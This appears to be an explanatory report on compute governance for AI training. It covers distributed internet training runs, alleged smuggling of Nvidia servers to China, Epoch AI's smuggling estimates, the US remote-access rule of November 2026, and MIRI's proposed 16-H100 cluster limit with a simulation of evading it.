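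If computing power grows 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach the Folding@home ceiling in about fifteen months. Further growth would depend on commercial investment on the scale of bitcoin mining. Leading AI companies have that kind of money, but Epoch AI expects them to keep building their own data centres, which are more efficient. It therefore thinks internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. Even if they caught up in computing power, their models would still be behind because of the losses from infrequent exchanges and compression.

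The runs since then have not kept up the earlier pace. Covenant-72B is within the range that Epoch AI gave three months before its release, and Pluralis-8B used a fifteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B. Two runs are too few to establish a slowdown, especially as Pluralis was testing the use of small cards rather than trying to set a size record.

### Who could gather the chips

Covenant-72B was not a large project for an organisation with its own hardware. On the assumptions used earlier for training thresholds, about 140 H100s, filling 18 servers, could do the same computation in 100 days. An owner would normally keep those servers together, because that is simpler and faster.

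The owner might still separate the chips to keep each site below a legal limit, as an evader does in a simulation of a proposed limit of 16 H100s. If that limit were expressed in H100-equivalents, it would still cover a typical participant in Covenant-72B, whose eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by total processing performance.

A training run at the EU threshold needs about 360 servers with eight H100s each for 100 days. Spreading them over 360 buildings would increase the computation needed. If each server held its own copy of the model and the loss from DiLoCo grew as in the extrapolation above, the developer would need about three times the computation to match a central run. Spreading out the servers would therefore do little for a state that has trouble importing chips.

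A small group with twenty RTX 5090s, by contrast, would need about nine years to match the computation in Covenant-72B, so it would have to recruit other people's hardware. Recruitment on that scale is hard to do quietly, and a government that objected to such a project would know whom to approach. Covenant AI's participants registered on a public blockchain and exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large internet company. Pluralis published the progress of its run, checked every machine before admitting it and issued credentials that expired, so it could exclude anyone by refusing to renew them.

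Such a group could more realistically improve an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which nodes can do separately, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the nodes that generated the attempts supplied four times as much computation as those that adjusted the model.

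Someone who only wants to use a capable model has less reason to organise a network, because the free 27-billion-parameter models run on a single gaming card. By the earlier estimate, those models took more than three times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B.

Public networks could nevertheless weaken rules on training itself. Epoch AI points out that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, it can't reach models small enough for a network to train. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could exceed the EU threshold without a large data centre. The AI Act's duties would still apply to the model's developer, but it might be hard to say who that was. In Pluralis's design, no contributor holds the complete model, and the company is working on a version in which nobody could extract the weights from the network.

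## Super Micro and the resale of restricted servers

Some Chinese buyers of AI hardware obtain complete servers, with restricted data-centre chips and fast links already installed, rather than gaming cards. Another company buys the servers legally and sends them on. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors have charged three people associated with the manufacturer Super Micro Computer over the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Estimates of the total volume of this smuggling vary widely, mainly because nobody knows how much goes unnoticed.

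### The charges

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. It accounts for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor.

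The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly arranged for managers at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Liaw, Chang and the managers allegedly produced false records so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

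The United States did not then require a licence to ship such servers to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so the sale to Company-1 did not need one. The alleged crime was the unlicensed onward shipment to China and the deception that made it possible.

Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it could not have stored or used everything it ordered, and that most of it ended up in China. They give a dollar figure for shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there.

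Business Standard attributes the rush that spring to a Biden administration rule that would have required licences for Southeast Asia from mid-May. When the government announced the rule in January 2025, Liaw allegedly wrote to a manager at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Trump administration dropped the rule before enforcing it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Company-1's purchases at about 80,000 chips, equal to roughly 141,000 H100s. With eight chips in each server, that would be 10,000 servers at $250,000 each. At that price, the $510 million would buy about 2,000 servers, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used earlier, that is about enough to complete a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the allegation is true, a single front company sent this hardware to China over about three weeks.

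The 1995 study *Building on the Basics* assumed that a manufacturer that sells directly knows its customers. Super Micro sold directly to the front company, Company-1, but this offered no protection if one of Super Micro's own directors was helping to mislead its compliance staff. Its managers also had a commercial reason not to look too closely at Company-1, which accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

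### The staged inspections

Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025. Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection in December, after Sun and a broker had put labels and serial numbers on them. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this. Sun also allegedly lied to the Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

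Counting boxes and reading serial numbers confirms only that objects with the right labels are present. An inspector would have learned more by switching on a few servers chosen at random.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, so the government did stop some deliveries. But the indictment came ten months after the rush of spring 2025, and by then the servers had allegedly been in China for a long time.

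### The case in December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun admitted his own part in the scheme, but his plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

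Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start on 2 November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports a delay until March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and said it was cooperating with the government. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators traced servers to the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Taiwan has indicted nine people in a related case about newer Nvidia chips. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*,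 Singapore is also investigating Super Micro and has complained that the company's cooperation is limited, which Super Micro denies.

### Operation Gatekeeper and Earthmade

Two other American cases involved less money and came to light in different ways.

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in funding came from China. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with related conspiracies. Gong's alleged associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be supplying American customers or countries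 that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly relabelled the chips with a fake company's name.

Investigators intervened while some of the goods were still in the United States. CyberScoop describes a seizure in Atlanta in February 2025 and an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse. In total, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's H100s as having reached China.

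Greg Lui, whose alleged trade in gaming cards is described above, owns Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced three charges against him, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. He allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, but an FBI official alleged that he had sold them to the Chinese government.

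Most of the evidence that prosecutors have described against Lui comes from ordinary business records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), they cite an order for 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million and a packing list showing shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon after, one of Lui's alleged partners wrote to a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. Bank records show that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies.

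Each server in that order cost about $280,000. At that price, the full $300 million would have bought almost 1,100 servers containing about 8,500 H100s. The real numbers must be lower because Lui allegedly shipped other products too.

| Case | Value | Status | Known evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; one fugitive | Camera footage, messages, an inspection |
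| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged | Seized goods, an undercover agent, money transfers |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | Charged in October 2026 | Emails, shipping papers, bank records |

Investigators recovered a substantial share of the goods only in Gatekeeper. The 27 servers and the bank transfers in the Earthmade case date from 2023 and 2024, roughly two years before the arrest. Prosecution that late can deter other dealers and shut down a network, but it doesn't recover computing power from the buyers.

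### Megaspeed's inventory

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, attracted attention because its chip purchases did not match its inventory. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI converts the difference of about 50,000 chips to roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents.

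NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reports that the US investigation began with routine checks for diversion. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American officials inspected its sites around the same time. In November 2026 the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

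A gap in an inventory does not show where the missing chips went. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang, rejects reports about business* reports that Singapore police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over possible false declarations about servers, but are still investigating the company.

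### Epoch AI's two models

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much restricted computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so the researchers built one model of each stage. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and record the resulting totals. The estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, not computing power rented abroad, which was generally legal for Chinese customers at the time.

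The diversion model starts from a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases on the list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
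| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Six smaller cases | about 5,800 | about 5,500 |

Because some allegations will prove false or exaggerated, Epoch AI then counts only part of the reported volume, with a median of 80 per cent and a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It treats the biggest cases individually. For Super Micro it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, while for Megaspeed it allows for the possibility that none did. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to public notice, which has a median of about 25 per cent. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI puts a 90 per cent chance on the true number being between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

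The resale model works from the Chinese market, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers:

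chips = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share sold through dealers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric midpoints are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so the total number smuggled would be around 144,000. The simulation draws from the full ranges in each run.

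For 2025, the model widens the range of dealers to between 20 and 200 because fewer reporters were counting them. It also allows for much larger sales between April and July, when the United States blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In those months one dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

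Epoch AI combines the two models, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Weighting the two models' medians, 530,000 and 700,000, in the same way would give less than 615,000. The combined median is higher because the researchers averaged individual simulation draws instead of the medians. Both models produce a few very large totals, and averaging the draws spreads their influence across more of the results.

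Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if the two models' errors differ, but the models share some evidence. Super Micro's products were popular on the black market that the Financial Times investigated during the H20 ban, so some of the same servers may have influenced both models.

### The unknown detection rate

A median of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives very different totals:

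| Share of diversion detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent in its main text, and between 10 and 60 per cent in a note. No direct evidence on chips exists, so it drew on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33 per cent. It expects a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. In the Earthmade case, for example, bank records from 2024 became evidence in 2026.

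Applying one rate to every case may also be misleading. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the listed volume, so multiplying the total by four implies that several more operations of that size remain undiscovered. But a company that orders 10,000 servers is probably easier to notice than a student who carries six chips across a border, as in another listed case. If so, the undetected cases are mostly small, and the diversion model overstates the total.

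The resale model is less exposed to this error because it does not use the detection rate. But the high estimate for its main input, the number of chips a typical dealer sells, is almost sixty times the low one. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. The diversion model alone would not justify that confidence, because its range starts at 180,000.

### Earlier estimates

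Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their figure as the starting point for an estimate that included 2025. Epoch AI's comparison, which uses slightly different medians, looks like this:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
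|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing power is 54 per cent higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each with more computing power than two H100s. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support the view that a large share were Blackwells.

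The three estimates agree within their margins of error, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and several of its inputs from CNAS. An error in the original assumption about sales per dealer would therefore affect all three.

### What the hardware adds up to

At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. The listed cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself, which was therefore about 1.2 million. On that basis, the smuggled share was about a fifth at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and well over half at the high end.

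The smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about 3 per cent of the world's installed base, similar to the holdings of xAI, a leading American developer. However, xAI controls all of its chips, whereas many separate Chinese companies bought the smuggled ones. Together, the smuggled chips could in principle perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but nothing in the cases suggests that any one developer has them all.

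Smuggling is also expensive for the buyer. Company-1 paid about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price 660,000 would cost about $12 billion. Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, which would raise the total to $18 billion to $23 billion. A state or large technology company could afford this over two years, but the controls would still reduce what it gets, since the same money would have bought up to twice as much computing power legally.

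Most of the alleged volume is whole servers rather than loose cards. A buyer can install a server with eight linked chips in an ordinary data centre and connect it to others, without the rebuilding and slow connections that limit gaming cards. The hardware is dispersed only in transit, as it passes through warehouses, freight companies and dealers in lots of a few hundred chips. Once installed, it needs the same power as any other server. In eight-chip servers, 660,000 H100s would draw about 840 megawatts, although Blackwells need less electricity for the same work.

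Diversion therefore matters mainly to a state or large firm under export controls. A state that has joined a treaty could use the same methods to get chips that inspectors never counted.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia has responded to each case by stressing its compliance work. After Operation Gatekeeper, the company said that sales of older products on the second-hand market also face strict scrutiny (Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China*, 2025). In March 2026 it called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said that it does not service or support diverted systems (Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026). After Lui's arrest it again called diversion a losing proposition and added that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged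 With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*).

Withholding support does hurt buyers, especially companies that run thousands of servers and need spare parts. But buyers who pay up to twice the normal price evidently expect the servers to be worth it. Dealers who escape prosecution make good profits. One broker on Epoch AI's list reportedly resold servers worth $180 million for $230 million.

Nvidia can also inspect large customers. "William", another broker on the list, arranged a $120 million order so big that Nvidia required an on-site visit to check the installation. Epoch AI nevertheless counts all 2,400 chips in that order as allegedly smuggled.

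### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responds to diversion and to the rental of chips abroad. The interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers and formally repeals the unenforced rule that allegedly worried Liaw.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries and will review each application individually. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts certain approved companies.

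Recipients with an American parent company are exempt in the five countries, but the exporter must report every such shipment to BIS each month. The reports include the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026).

Under a licence requirement, the Super Micro orders would have gone to BIS before shipment, and both the government and the seller's compliance staff would have had to believe the claim that Company-1 was the end user. BIS would still have depended heavily on documents from the people making that claim. The new requirement also would not cover sales within the United States, where some of the alleged Gatekeeper buyers obtained their chips.

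Smugglers may also move to countries not on the list. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

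The other main provision covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or about 95 servers. Only 200 Blackwell Ultra chips would reach it. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one customer's work between connected sites.

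A customer with 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit mostly prevents training large models and still allows plenty of fine-tuning and use. The same chips could handle more than 10,000 long tasks at once, by the earlier estimate for Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model.

Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that starts supplying a restricted company above the limit after the sale needs a licence itself. One already doing so when the rule took effect has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or posts, although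 Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to give them just 90 days.

Rental is easier to control than smuggling because a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks these conditions. But rental was also a legal alternative to smuggling. By restricting it, the new rule may make smuggled servers more valuable to companies that can no longer rent, while its licence requirements make those servers harder to obtain.

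## A proposal to register clusters above sixteen H100s

The American limit of 758 H100s applies only to customers from certain countries. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, have proposed a much lower limit for everyone. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of such systems, possibly for decades. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor it. No government has adopted the treaty, and its drafters accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. But few proposals go so far in trying to control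 small sites, and a later simulation estimates what it would cost to evade this one.

### The limits on training

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

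| Training run | Computation | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning of a 27-billion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP | Free |
| Pluralis, first run | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | Free |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval |
| A new 27-billion-parameter model | about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

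The treaty would still let anyone run models that developers had already released, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop this. It would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that seems well placed for the small models that fit on a gaming card. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning starts to improve general capability at 14.4 per cent of the original training computation, or about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 27 billion parameters. The treaty would therefore ban fine-tuning on that scale, but training the model in a narrow skill would stay far below every limit.

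### What counts as a cluster

The treaty covers any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which means a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. MIRI added the memory test in 2026. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task over any network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would be a covered cluster, but two would not.

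The definition also includes gaming cards. Going by TPP, an owner could keep up to 37 RTX 5090s in one place without registering them. But TPP overstates how fast these cards train models, and 37 of them would train a model only about half as fast as 16 H100s.

Newer data-centre chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers. Four Blackwell Ultra chips are below it on both tests, but a server with eight has nearly twice the permitted computing power. An owner could therefore have two full servers from the H100's generation without registering, but would have to register a single full server from the current generation.

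### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose the number mainly by calculating how long an unregistered cluster would need to reach the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform 31.68 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. If they achieve half that speed, the time to reach the lower limit is

10^22 ÷ (31.68 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds

or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take two years. On the assumptions used earlier for training thresholds (16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of the rated speed), the times are 18 days and five years. So the limit would not stop a private owner from passing 10^22 FLOP without approval, but it would make a banned run on one permitted cluster very slow.

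The limit also had to be high enough not to affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The limit on connection speed has a similar purpose. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits per second is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

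The third consideration was enforcement, where the 16-chip limit looks weakest. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a data centre of 100,000 chips easily and one of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They settled on 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. This is a bad sign by the test in *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 study of supercomputer exports, because the smallest cluster the drafters think worth controlling is well below the smallest they are confident governments can find.

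Better algorithms would make the problem worse. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The limit would have to fall equally fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to 0.6 after three, which is less computing power than two RTX 5090s provide. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. If that restriction failed, the limit of 16 H100s would soon be too high.

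### The limit in current US rules

The US rule of November 2026 sets its limit at a TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s, which is 47 times the treaty's limit. On the 16-bit assumptions above, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest the treaty would allow anyone, in about 39 days.

The treaty would restrict what anyone can train, so it would cover every owner, while the US rule is meant to keep rented computing power from companies in restricted countries. The US rule therefore doesn't require an American company to get a licence for chips it runs for its own use, however many it has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a cloud company may need a licence to serve a Chinese customer, even through an intermediary. According to Katten, the rule also applies to a customer that trains models on behalf of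 a restricted company.

Both limits count sites that work together as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "linked data centers" in the US rule as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A commercial cloud company knows which of its own sites are linked, and it must keep records on its customers. The treaty's inspectors would have the harder task of discovering that several small private sites, each legal by itself, were training one model.

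MIRI acknowledges this weakness. Under the treaty, a network of small nodes training a model together already counts as one cluster, so hiding it from the coalition would be a violation. But inspectors who found one node might not be able to prove it belonged to a network.

### Rahman's simulation

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who tries to exploit this weakness. Rahman works at MIRI, so the institute is testing its own proposal. The developer has plenty of money but keeps every node at or below the computing power of 16 H100s. The nodes communicate over ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections and train with DiLoCo, the method behind several of the models described earlier, in which nodes exchange data infrequently. The simulation covers only pre-training, which needs the most computation and communication.

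The developer has 740 days. Rahman took this figure from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. If these rates are high, a run that starts later on better hardware will overtake a long run already under way. At recent rates, the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow growth to 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending, which gives 740 days. A treaty that slows progress also gives an evader more time, because a model that takes two years to train is less likely to be obsolete when it is finished.

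### How the efficiency model works

A scattered network wastes some of its computation. The simulation first estimates how much a single central cluster would need for the same result, if it trained a model of the same size:

usable computation = raw computation × interval factor × compression factor × divergence factor

Each factor is between 0 and 1, and a factor of 0.9 means a loss of 10 per cent.

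- **Interval.** Nodes that train for many steps between exchanges work with outdated parameters. For *H* steps, the factor is 1 − α × log10(*H*), where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters and larger for smaller models.
- **Compression.** Rahman sets this factor at 0.99 for corrections compressed 150-fold, based on the results of Covenant-72B.
- **Divergence.** Averaging copies that have drifted apart gives a worse model than training a single copy. In most of the runs this causes the largest loss, with factors from 0.15 to 0.90.

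When a model is split between nodes, the simulation adds a fourth factor for the loss from compressing the intermediate results they exchange.

A final correction is for model size:

quality-adjusted computation = usable computation × size factor

For any amount of computation, there is a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A small node cannot hold a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is ideal. The size factor measures how much computation this wastes.

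The cheapest simulated network that reaches 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, shows how the steps fit together. It has 34 nodes, each with 16 GH200s. The GH200 is an Nvidia module with the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but up to 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Each node can perform 31.68 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, and the published totals imply that it achieves about 40 per cent of that. Over 740 days, or 63.9 million seconds, the raw computation is

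34 × 31.68 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 63.9 million ≈ 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP

The nodes exchange corrections every 19 steps, so the interval factor is about 0.94. Rahman puts the product of all three factors at 0.37, which leaves about 0.40 for divergence:

2.75 × 10^25 × 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The model has 160 billion parameters and trains on about seven times the ideal amount of text for its size. The size factor is 0.625, so the quality-adjusted result is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A well-planned run in one data centre could produce an equally good model with less than a quarter of the raw computation.

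The last correction is probably too severe in this case. Developers often train small models for longer than the ideal because they are cheaper to run, and Rahman considers the correction too pessimistic for modest amounts of extra training. Epoch AI's finding that recent models used about 20 times the recommended amount of data supports this view.

### What the networks would cost

| Target | Nodes | Chips in each node | Quality-adjusted computation | Hardware cost |
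|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | 16 GH200s | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | 16 GH200s | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91.3 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 50 A100s | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | 16 H100s | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.32 billion |
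| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.80 billion |

The targets refer to usable computation, before the correction for model size. The costs include servers and networking but not electricity, premises or staff.

The treaty's own limit costs by far the least to break, but the first row shows little about distributed training. It has only two clusters of the permitted size, and by the drafters' calculation one such cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years anyway. The second row is more worrying for the treaty, because seven nodes working at the simulated rate would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven months, for $6.3 million.

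In the table, the network that reaches 10^26 FLOP costs about 120 times as much as the one that reaches 10^25, but its quality-adjusted computation is only 3.3 times as high. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model about as good as one trained on a central cluster with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated training computation for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

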